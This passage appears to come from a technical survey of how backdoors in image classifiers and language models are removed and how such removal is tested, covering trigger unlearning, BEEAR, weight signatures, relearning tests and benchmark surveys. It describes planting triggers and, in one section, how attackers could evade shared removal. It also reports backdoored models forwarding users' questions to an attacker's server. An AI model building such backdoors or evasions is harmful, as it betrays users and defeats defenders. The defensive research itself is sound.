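In Gaperon 8B, unlearning either language trigger disabled the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor also weakened both language backdoors. This matters to defenders because the lower-case backdoor was planted long after the other two, and a defender who plants a backdoor in a suspect model will also do so after the attacker.

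These results don't fully match the region that Abad and colleagues describe, which leads to one output. French text and capital letters are different outputs, so if the two backdoors share something, it probably comes earlier in the computation. Kulumba and colleagues found that early layers of Gaperon 8B gather information about the trigger and later layers turn it into French. Several triggers might share part of the early stage, and unlearning one trigger could weaken that part for all of them.

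Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences depend on a broader or more robust mechanism. A simpler possibility is that a model learns one fixed sentence more firmly in 50 steps than it learns a style of writing.

### Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues proposed that unlearning one backdoor disables another if both removals change the model in similar ways. To test this, they defined the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD).

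Suppose we want to know whether unlearning German resembles unlearning French. We take English passages that end with the French trigger and run them through the model before and after each removal. For every attention head and MLP, we measure how far its activations at the last token have moved, and average this over the passages. If d_b′(ℓ) is the average shift at component ℓ after unlearning backdoor b′, and d_b(ℓ) is the shift after unlearning b itself, the distance is

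CASD(b′, b) = Σ |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|,

where the sum runs over all components. Here is an invented example with three components:

| Component | Shift after unlearning French | After unlearning German | After unlearning Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| MLP | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Distance from French | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Before any unlearning, all the shifts are zero and the distance is 1.0. Unlearning German moves the model most of the way to where unlearning French would take it, so we expect it to disable the French trigger. Unlearning Bob changes little.

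In Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that disabled the French trigger ended with a CASD below about 300, an average gap of less than 0.3 for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. ASR stayed high until CASD approached a threshold, then fell sharply. Thresholds varied between models, and in Gaperon 8B they were higher for the backdoors from pre-training.

Across all the backdoors, a smaller distance usually went with a lower ASR. Bouger and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise and fall together. The correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the four Llama and Qwen models, 0.721 in Gaperon 8B and 0.695 in Gaperon 1B. The paper describes the Llama and Qwen figures as means, but three of the four match the correlations that its appendix gives for all backdoors pooled. Correlations for individual backdoors could be much lower,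 such as 0.537 for French in Llama 3.2 1B.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each point is one step of a removal, and successive steps of the same removal are not independent. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because successful removals would resemble each other whatever made them succeed. Once the French trigger stops working, the model's activations lead to an English word instead of a French one, so they must have changed, probably in much the same places as when the model unlearns French directly. The evidence would be more convincing if CASD could predict which triggers will fail before their ASR starts to drop.

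CASD also ignores the direction of each shift. If two removals move a head's activations equally far in opposite directions, the distance for that head is zero. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that removals with similar shifts can produce different activations.

The sharp fall in ASR resembles what we would expect if several routes depended on one region, but it could also occur if the backdoor weakened steadily. The model generated its most likely token at every step, so if French gradually became less likely, the output would stay French until an English word became more likely, and then switch.

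### Did the model learn to ignore three strange words?

Bouger and colleagues raise an important objection to their own results. Every trigger was three rare words in the middle of normal text, so the model may simply have learned to ignore phrases of that kind. Removal would then spread to other triggers because they looked alike, and it might not reach a trigger with a different form.

This can't be the whole explanation, since the triggers for the fixed sentences have the same form and mostly survived. The researchers also ran a small test in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the owl backdoor, but unlearning the owl trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor. So at least some of the effect can carry over between very different triggers.

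They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors, because French and positive sentiment were not strongly linked to begin with. Repeating the test with French and capital letters would be more informative.

### Planting backdoors to catch unknown ones

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoors and then unlearn them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. An earlier paper, *Backdoor Collapse*, tested a defence of this kind, called Locphylax.

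The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", until both make it answer "What can I say". An additional loss brings the two triggers' last-layer activations closer together. The defender then fine-tunes the model again on the same triggers, this time paired with correct answers.

After the first stage, the attacker's trigger also produces the defender's answer. In one example, the trigger "Current year 2024" originally made a model begin its answers with "Aha". After the defender planted the new triggers, the same phrase produced "What can I say?" instead.

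The paper emphasises that the old and new triggers gather in one part of the last layer's feature space. This is unsurprising, because inputs that lead to the same answer should have similar activations just before the output, and the researchers attribute the gathering to the overwritten answers. The overwriting is more interesting, since the attacker's trigger shares no words with the defender's. The attacker's trigger also seems to take a new path through the model. In one model, before the defender planted the new triggers, disabling single heads in layers 5 and 11 reduced the attacker's ASR by 97% on average. Afterwards, the reduction was about 20%, while disabling heads in layers 4 and 7 reduced ASR by more than 90%.

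To interpret the overwriting, we would need to know how the model responds to a strange phrase that nobody has used as a trigger. If it also responded with "What can I say", it would have learned to give that answer to anything out of place, and we could infer little from the overwriting about how backdoors are related.

The main experiments used triggers of three lengths in models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives ASR before and after Locphylax.

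| Attacker's trigger | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "cf" | 90.20% → 0.64% | 88.44% → 7.50% | 98.00% → 8.25% |
| "Current year 2024" | 96.60% → 9.20% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| A passage of Shakespeare | 100% → 7.80% | 94.50% → 1.25% | 100% → 5.00% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left average ASRs of 41% to 90%. Locphylax worked about as well on the Shakespeare passage as on the shorter triggers, which is good evidence that the defender's triggers don't have to resemble the attacker's. But the backdoor only added "Aha" to an answer. The 4.41% average ASR reported in the abstract as "across multiple benchmarks" is the average of these nine results, all from the same task.

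The researchers also tested backdoors planted by editing the weights directly or by tampering with human feedback during training, and report attack success rates of at most 8.25%. In another test, where the model first refused a request and then answered it anyway, Locphylax reduced the attack success rate to zero in both models, but with only 26 examples.

### Training against one internal shift

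In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had taken a different approach that doesn't require planting anything. They plotted the activations of several backdoored language models and found that each model's trigger moved the activations in a fairly consistent direction. So they looked for one shift δ in a model's activations that would have the same effect as a trigger.

BEEAR alternates between two steps, much like I-BAU, which has the same first author. It first finds the δ that minimises

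average of [L(x, δ; "Sure") − L(x, δ; refusal)]

over a set of harmful requests x. L is small when the model, with δ added to its activations, is likely to give the stated answer. The resulting shift therefore makes the model start to comply instead of refusing. BEEAR then trains the model to refuse even with δ in place, while also training it on ordinary prompts to keep it useful. It adds δ at the ninth of 32 layers, to the last five tokens of the prompt.

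Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models, each with one backdoor. In seven of them, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. These triggers were 2 to 60 tokens long, and BEEAR reduced their attack success rates from 82–99% to 0–9%. With its trigger present, the eighth model, a sleeper agent, wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR was applied and in none afterwards. For this model, the defender had examples of insecure code from the attacker's own dataset, so the defender already knew the behaviour.

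They also compared BEEAR with a defence that searches for text instead of an internal shift. This second defence finds a string that makes the model comply when appended to a request, then trains the model to refuse despite the string. The planted trigger was 12 tokens long and had an ASR of about 90% before the repairs.

| What the defender trains against | ASR, trigger at the end | ASR, trigger at the start |
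|---|---|---|
| A 3-token string at the end | 41.66% | 87.50% |
| A 12-token string at the end | 6.55% | 79.16% |
| An internal shift (BEEAR) | 5.00% | 8.33% |

The strings worked well only if they matched the trigger's length and position. One internal shift covered cases that the strings missed, which supports defending the model by acting on its activations. The result also fits the earlier sleeper-agent experiment, in which training on prompts taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

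But the shift may not be specific to the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work that found a consistent internal signal controlling whether ordinary models refuse harmful requests. A search for a shift from refusal to compliance would therefore probably find one in a clean model too. BEEAR may work because these backdoors switch off ordinary refusals, and its training protects the refusal mechanism against interference. This would explain why Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to work less well when the attacker has a different goal, such as inserting links to particular websites. Each model also had only one backdoor, so the results can't show whether several backdoors in one model share a shift.

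### A signature in the weights

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) look for the parts of a model that change whenever someone plants a backdoor. They first tested where the changes matter in Llama 2 7B by undoing part of the attacker's training. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes to attention, but not when they undid the changes to the MLPs. When they left the attention changes in place, they had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers to remove the backdoor. They conclude that many layers store copies of the link between trigger and behaviour, and that attention mainly amplifies the trigger. The attention-head studies described earlier suggest a larger role for attention, but those researchers switched off whole heads instead of undoing the changes from training.

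The defence works as follows:

1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune both copies in a pair on the same clean data, but also plant a new backdoor in one of them. For example, "PurpleWolf" might produce an insult.
2. Subtract the weights of the clean copy from those of the backdoored one. Any backdoor that was already in the suspect model is in both copies, so it should largely cancel out.
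3. Score each MLP channel by how much it changed and how consistently it changed across the six pairs.
4. Reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model, then fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples.

If Δ_ij is the difference for channel j in pair i, the score is

s_j = average of ‖Δ_ij‖ + 0.01 × average of max(0, cos(Δ_ij, Δ_kj)),

where the second average covers every two pairs i and k. The cosine is high if planting different backdoors pushed the channel in the same direction.

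Li and Kim tested five kinds of trigger, including single words, phrases and combinations. In Llama 2 7B, resetting 3% of the MLP channels reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of backdoors that cause refusals from 82.01% to 6.67%. In the 13B version, ASR fell from 84.75% to 26.46%, so the method removed only part of the backdoors' effect. For backdoors that cause insults, average ASR in the 7B model fell from 28.16% to 2.10%, but two of the five attacks had an ASR below 5% before any repair. In a model built for programming, the method reduced ASR from 67.36% to 2.01% for a backdoor that inserts a line of malicious code.

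The second term of the score, which measures consistency, hardly affected ASR, although it should be important if there is a common signature. In one test, ASR was 10.66% with the term and 10.26% without it. Using more pairs did help, lowering ASR from 40.91% with one pair to 10.66% with six.

The most useful experiment applies a signature from one backdoor to others. Li and Kim derived the signature from models in which a single word triggers insults.

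| Backdoor | No repair | Its own signature | Transferred signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, three triggers together | 60.00% | 6.50% | 5.00% |
| Insults, "Discussing OpenAI" | 13.68% | 1.01% | 3.09% |
| Refusals, single word | 98.84% | 7.54% | 84.26% |

The signature was nearly useless when the behaviour changed, though changing the trigger made little difference. A defender using this method therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to guess roughly what the attacker wants the model to do.

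*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a method that plants one backdoor and then removes it. Backdoors for the same task caused similar internal changes even with different types of trigger, but the researchers warn that this may not hold when the tasks differ.

These limits seem to conflict with the strong link that Bouger and colleagues found between the French and capital-letter backdoors. The link may be strong because both backdoors make the model continue the passage in a different form, while refusals and insults have less in common. Bouger and colleagues also planted most of their backdoors together, which could have led the model to reuse the same components, although the Gaperon results show that backdoors can share components without being planted together.

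The learning rate may also matter. Bouger and colleagues found that removal spread further at higher rates. Li and Kim report that ordinary fine-tuning at an unusually high rate can also reduce ASR substantially. A control run of ordinary fine-tuning at each rate would show how much of the wider effect comes from unlearning a trigger.

*Plato's Form* (2026) presents ProtoPurify, a method that compares many clean and backdoored models to build a prototype of the changes that backdoors cause, then suppresses matching changes in a suspect model. The paper also tested the method on clean fine-tuned models, which matched the prototype only weakly and kept their performance after the repair. This suggests that the prototype captures changes more specific to backdoors than the general effects of fine-tuning.

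### How an attacker could avoid shared removal

If backdoors share internal structure, a defender can remove some of them without finding their triggers, because removing backdoors with known triggers could also affect the attacker's. The evidence is strongest for backdoors that produce similar behaviour. Locphylax and the method of Li and Kim both worked on triggers that looked quite different from the defender's.

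An attacker could respond by planting a backdoor that shares as little as possible with the others. Bouger and colleagues warn that attackers could aim for activation shifts far from those of common removals. An attacker who controls training could add a penalty for similarity, as Wang, Mei and colleagues did to hide image backdoors from FeatureRE. Zeng and colleagues suggest that triggers with more separate paths through the activations might evade BEEAR, though they doubt such backdoors would work reliably.

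Few of these defences have been tested against an attacker who knows about them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* does not include such a test. *Plato's Form* reports that ProtoPurify did better than six other methods in several settings, including adaptive attacks.

The attacker may not need anything so elaborate, since the Bob and Alice backdoors survived most removals even though nobody designed them to. A real attacker might well want a fixed output, such as a web address or a line of code. Li and Kim removed a backdoor of this type, but only after practising on the same kind of behaviour.

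A defender also can't use CASD to check whether an unknown backdoor was close enough to be affected by the removal. Calculating the distance requires text containing the attacker's trigger and a version of the model that has unlearned it, and a defender who had both would no longer need the estimate.

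## How a defender can decide that a backdoor is gone

A repair can stop one attacker but leave the backdoor usable by another, so a defender has to decide which attackers to defend against before choosing a test.

| Whom the defender fears | What that person can do | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who holds only the planted trigger | Add it to inputs, perhaps a little distorted by printing or compression | ASR of the planted trigger and of ordinary variations on it |
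| Someone who can query the model | Adjust the trigger, or look for a new one, by trial and error | Searches that use only the model's answers |
| Someone who has the weights | Search with gradients | A fresh search, compared with the same search on a clean model |
| A user who will fine-tune the model | Bring the backdoor back by accident or with poisoned data | The relearning test, and a trial of the planned fine-tuning |

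An attacker who poisoned a public dataset may belong in the top row. A supplier who trained the whole model is more dangerous because they have the original weights, even if the defender keeps the repaired ones secret. Abad and colleagues found that noise made before trigger unlearning often still worked afterwards, so a supplier could make noise using the original weights and use it on the repaired model. A defender who kept the original weights can try the same attack.

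The bottom row covers many ordinary users. Dunnett and colleagues cite a survey in which 48.1% of respondents relied on third-party models, typically fine-tuning them for their own purposes.

### What each test needs

These are the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest. The costs assume 1,000 images and the settings that earlier experiments used.

| Test | What the defender needs | Computation |
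|---|---|---|
| ASR of the planted trigger | The trigger | 1,000 runs of the model |
| ASR of altered versions | The trigger, plus the weights or query access if a search chooses the alterations | 1,000 runs per fixed alteration, or up to 10,000 queries per image for a query-only search |
| Fresh search compared with a clean model | The defended model's weights and a matching clean model | About 200,000 optimisation steps per model, at 200 per image |
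| Similarity of activations to the backdoored model | The trigger, the original weights and a clean model | 1,000 runs of each of three models |
| Speed of relearning | A few poisoned examples and a clean model | Five training passes over 1,000 images for each model |

Relearning takes much less computation than a fresh search, although it comes last in the table. Training the clean model usually takes the most computation. Training a CIFAR-10 network for 100 passes over 50,000 images means processing five million images, far more than any of these tests requires except a long query-only search.

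The order is only approximate. A model that has thoroughly unlearned the real trigger can pass the relearning test and may still fail a fresh search, so passing one test doesn't make the tests above it unnecessary.

### What a count of zero shows

Suppose a tester stamps the white square on 1,000 images that are not aeroplanes, and the defended model never answers "aeroplane". If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%. For n images the limit is roughly 3/n, so 100 images give a limit of 3%, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000.

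The limit applies only to the white square, and only to images like the ones in the sample. Testing more images would not extend it to faint stripes. Trying 1,000 random patterns would not help much either. If one pattern in a million works, the tester has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, whereas an attacker can search for one by following gradients.

A low ASR can also mean that the repair broke the model. If the attacker's target class is "aeroplane", a network that labels every image "frog" has an ASR of zero. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested repairs on networks with almost no poisoned images and found that one method, ABL, destroyed 41 of 50. Testers therefore need to report accuracy as well, preferably for each class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair on CIFAR-100 that cut an Input-Aware trigger's ASR to 0.05% and raised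 overall accuracy by 0.72 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by 24 to 26 points.

A defender can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a few successful attacks to a backdoor when they have another cause. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that a clean classifier also puts some triggered images in the target class. To account for these, a defender can measure the attack success rate (ASR) on a clean model with the same triggered images, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* does.

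A defender can also test altered versions of the trigger, which checks more than the original pattern but not every possible one. A tester can shift a square trigger, compress the image, or drop a word from a trigger phrase. These tests are easy to run, but they cover only the changes that the tester thought of. Letting an optimiser choose the changes gives a harder test, but an optimiser can also find changes that fool a model with no backdoor.

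### A verdict on one model

Suppose the planted trigger has an ASR of 2% on a defended model, but a trigger found by a new search makes the model assign 94% of images to the attacker's class. A defender concerned only about the planted trigger might accept this model, especially if a clean model also scores about 2% on the same images. Whether the 94% is evidence of a remaining backdoor depends on how well the same search works on a clean model.

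If the clean model scores 85%, the backdoored model's score is nine points higher. With 1,000 images per model, the difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 12 points after allowing for sampling error, so it is probably real for these two networks. But two clean networks trained from different starting weights could differ by as much, and the defender would need to test several clean and several backdoored networks to rule that out. On this evidence, most of the search's success comes from fragility the model would have had without the backdoor.

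Because the clean model scored 85%, the defended model could exceed it by at most 15 points, so the defender should repeat both searches with smaller pixel changes. If the clean model then scores 20% and the defended one 25%, there is little sign of a surviving backdoor. If the defended one scores 70%, the larger pixel changes had masked a large difference.

Now suppose the clean model scores 10% at the original limit. The excess is 84 points, so the defended model is much easier to push into the attacker's class. This doesn't prove that the old backdoor is responsible, because the repair itself may have made the network fragile. Applying the same repair to the clean model would help separate the two explanations. If the clean model's score rises to 90% after the repair, the repair is the likely cause.

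Knowing whether the backdoor is gone does not settle whether to keep using the model. If the clean score is 85%, the backdoor may well be gone, but an attacker with the weights can still get the answer "aeroplane" 94% of the time. Replacing the model with a clean one would hardly help, so it would be better to keep the weights private or train for robustness. If the clean score is 10%, the defender should replace the model even if the repair, rather than a surviving backdoor, turns out to have caused the vulnerability, because a clean model would be much safer.

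All this assumes that the clean model is comparable to the one being tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how a mismatch can cause false alarms. Its detector, which looks for unusual changes in the weights of fine-tuned language models, flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. A fresh search could also give a wrong result if the clean model had a different training schedule.

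Nor can any of these scores rule out a backdoor built with cryptography so that no efficient search can find its triggers.

### Testing for a user who will fine-tune

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no score computed from a model's outputs can show that the model has forgotten its training data. They attach the original model's internal features to any model through weights of zero. The combined model gives the same output on every input as the model without the added features, so every such score stays the same, but its hidden layer still holds everything the original had learned.

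Someone who can only send inputs gains nothing from those hidden features, because the two models give the same output for every input. The proof matters more for fine-tuning, because training can quickly change the zero weights and connect the features to the output.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues look for such leftovers by training a new output layer on the activations at each layer and comparing the result with models trained from scratch without the poisoned data. They tried this on CIFAR-10 networks whose last layer had been edited to remove the directions separating known poisoned images from clean ones. The edit reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets trigger to 1.5%, but a new output layer trained on the features just before the edit brought it back to 94%. The same test on a clean model gave 1.5%.

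The Blend trigger shows why the clean figure is necessary. The same procedure gave 100% on the edited network, but it also gave 58% on a clean one. A network that has never seen the Blend pattern can evidently still represent it well enough for a new output layer to use. This kind of test can also miss a backdoor if the tester examines the wrong layer, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for every layer. The backdoor existence coefficient, which compares activations directly, has a further bias because a defended model starts as a copy of the backdoored one.

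Relearning tests whether brief training on a few poisoned images can revive what remains of the backdoor. After the last-layer edit, one training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images restored the BadNets trigger to 97% success, Blend to 100% and WaNet to 76%, while the same step left a clean model at 1–2%. Min and colleagues also saw backdoors return after most repairs, but they retrained for five passes over 1,000 images. The tester has to use few enough poisoned images that a clean model doesn't learn the backdoor too.

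Fine-tuning can strengthen a backdoor even when the new data contain no poisoned examples. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught two language models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to forward users' questions to an attacker's server. The models did this at most 0.2% of the time before they were trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so this training rewarded the models for contacting it. The rate rose to 40–98% on training questions and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones.

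A tester could easily have missed this. If a model contacts the server 0.2% of the time, a test of 500 questions has about a 37% chance of finding no cases. A short trial of the reinforcement learning might not have revealed it either. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the rate during training stayed at exactly 0% for the first 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300.

Nobody had repaired these models, so the experiment concerns weakly planted backdoors rather than failed removals. The effect also occurs only if the backdoor earns more reward than the model's own answers, and it did not appear in a model trained on data with less poison. A user who plans this kind of training should still test for the behaviour before, during and after it.

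### How researchers test removal in practice

Few published defences have gone through most of these tests. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security.

- About 73% tested on MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. The survey's conclusion says that these papers used "only" those datasets, but its introduction doesn't. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection with 1,000 classes.
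- About 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.
- Fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs. Some of these papers only detect backdoors and use other measures.

Most papers also didn't discuss what their defence does to a model without a backdoor.

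Abad, Krček and colleagues then ran nearly 2,800 successful experiments of their own, with default settings. Results depended heavily on the dataset. NAD did well on CIFAR-100 but ruined accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift, which works on the training data before training begins, combined a low ASR with good accuracy on ImageNet-1K. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single low figure in a paper may be partly luck.

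Xu and colleagues saw a similar difference between two set-ups. They trained 11 networks with BackdoorBench, a standard set of tools for comparing attacks and defences, and ordinary fine-tuning brought the ASR of a BadNets trigger down to 5% or less in all of them. Fine-tuning with the same settings did so in one of the eight networks they trained with their own code. A repair may not work as well on a new model as it did in a paper, so a defender has to test that model.

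The survey's closing guidelines recommend varied datasets and attacks, repeated runs, running times, results on clean models and an adaptive attacker. They don't include a fresh search on the repaired model or a relearning test. Three of the survey's researchers later worked on the fresh-search experiments in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

The US government's TrojAI programme comes closer to an official standard. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* scores repairs with a measure called fidelity:

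fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

A perfect repair scores 1. For language models, accuracy is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Clean models get 1 for the first factor, so a clean model left untouched also scores 1.

Fidelity uses only the planted trigger. If the ASR of the model in the worked example fell from 98% to 2% and its accuracy fell from 94% to 92%, its fidelity would be 0.96, whether a fresh search succeeded on 94% of images or on none.

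Results on language models were poor even by this lenient measure. The best entry on the leaderboard scored 0.52, and the planted triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. In a round on image classifiers, the best method in the report scored 0.97, partly by correcting the model's activations as each input arrived.

The report leaves the end user to decide which thresholds are acceptable. It calls complete removal an unsolved problem and warns that after a repair "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

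### Repair, retrain or discard

Since no test can certify a repair, a defender may prefer to retrain from a trusted checkpoint or use another model. Song and colleagues list limited access to the original data, computing costs, and deployment constraints as the usual obstacles to retraining.

For small image networks, data are probably a bigger obstacle than computing power. The experiments by Abad, Krček and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing, an average of about an hour and a half each, although runs on ImageNet-1K often hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours. The TrojAI organisers, by contrast, fine-tuned existing language models for their tests because training even the smaller ones from scratch took too much computing power.

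Retraining also fails if poisoned images remain in the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave the defender a tenth of the poisoned images, removed those, and retrained from scratch on the rest of the data. The triggers still worked 76–100% of the time, because the new network learned the same backdoor from the remaining poisoned images. A trusted checkpoint therefore has to come from before the poisoning, and the defender needs trusted data for any training after it.

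Repair needs less data, but it can reduce accuracy. The loss is hard to judge from published tables because the backdoored networks start at different levels of accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench trained its WaNet networks with a schedule that never lowered the learning rate. This left the networks less accurate than they could have been, so fine-tuning appeared to improve them. On nearly poison-free networks trained with this schedule, three repairs based on fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, but with a normal schedule they lowered it by 0.78 points.

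To measure how much accuracy is lost to the repair itself, they trained each network a second time with at most ten poisoned images and applied the same repair. In the BadNets experiments, seven methods reduced accuracy by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU). *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports much larger losses on clean models, averaging 20 to 31 points for NAD and I-BAU, the two existing methods that removed backdoors most thoroughly in its tests. The amount of clean data probably explains some of the variation between studies. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a method that prunes neurons and then fine-tunes reduced accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it.

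A defender with plenty of clean data can fine-tune for longer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* observes that this eventually removes a backdoor because it becomes equivalent to retraining. By then, however, the fine-tuning has taken as much computation as retraining would.

The clean-model comparison has the same difficulty, because anyone who can train a matching clean model could use it instead of the suspect one. The comparison is therefore most useful to researchers checking a repair method, or to a defender whose clean model is good enough for testing but not for the real task. Other defenders can use the rougher comparison between classes within the defended model.

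Discarding the model means paying for a replacement, which may have its own backdoor if it comes from an equally unknown supplier. But a defender who is willing to discard the model only needs to detect the backdoor by finding one route to it, instead of closing every route. Abad and colleagues point out that detection is easier if the backdoor is a wide region, because any pattern that reaches the region will reveal it.

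A pattern found by searching a model for a backdoor may be an ordinary adversarial example unless it works on many images and fails on clean models. In Sun and colleagues' user study, people with only basic training found patches like this. Attackers can make such patterns harder to find by training the model not to respond to patterns that only resemble the trigger, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model is safe to keep.
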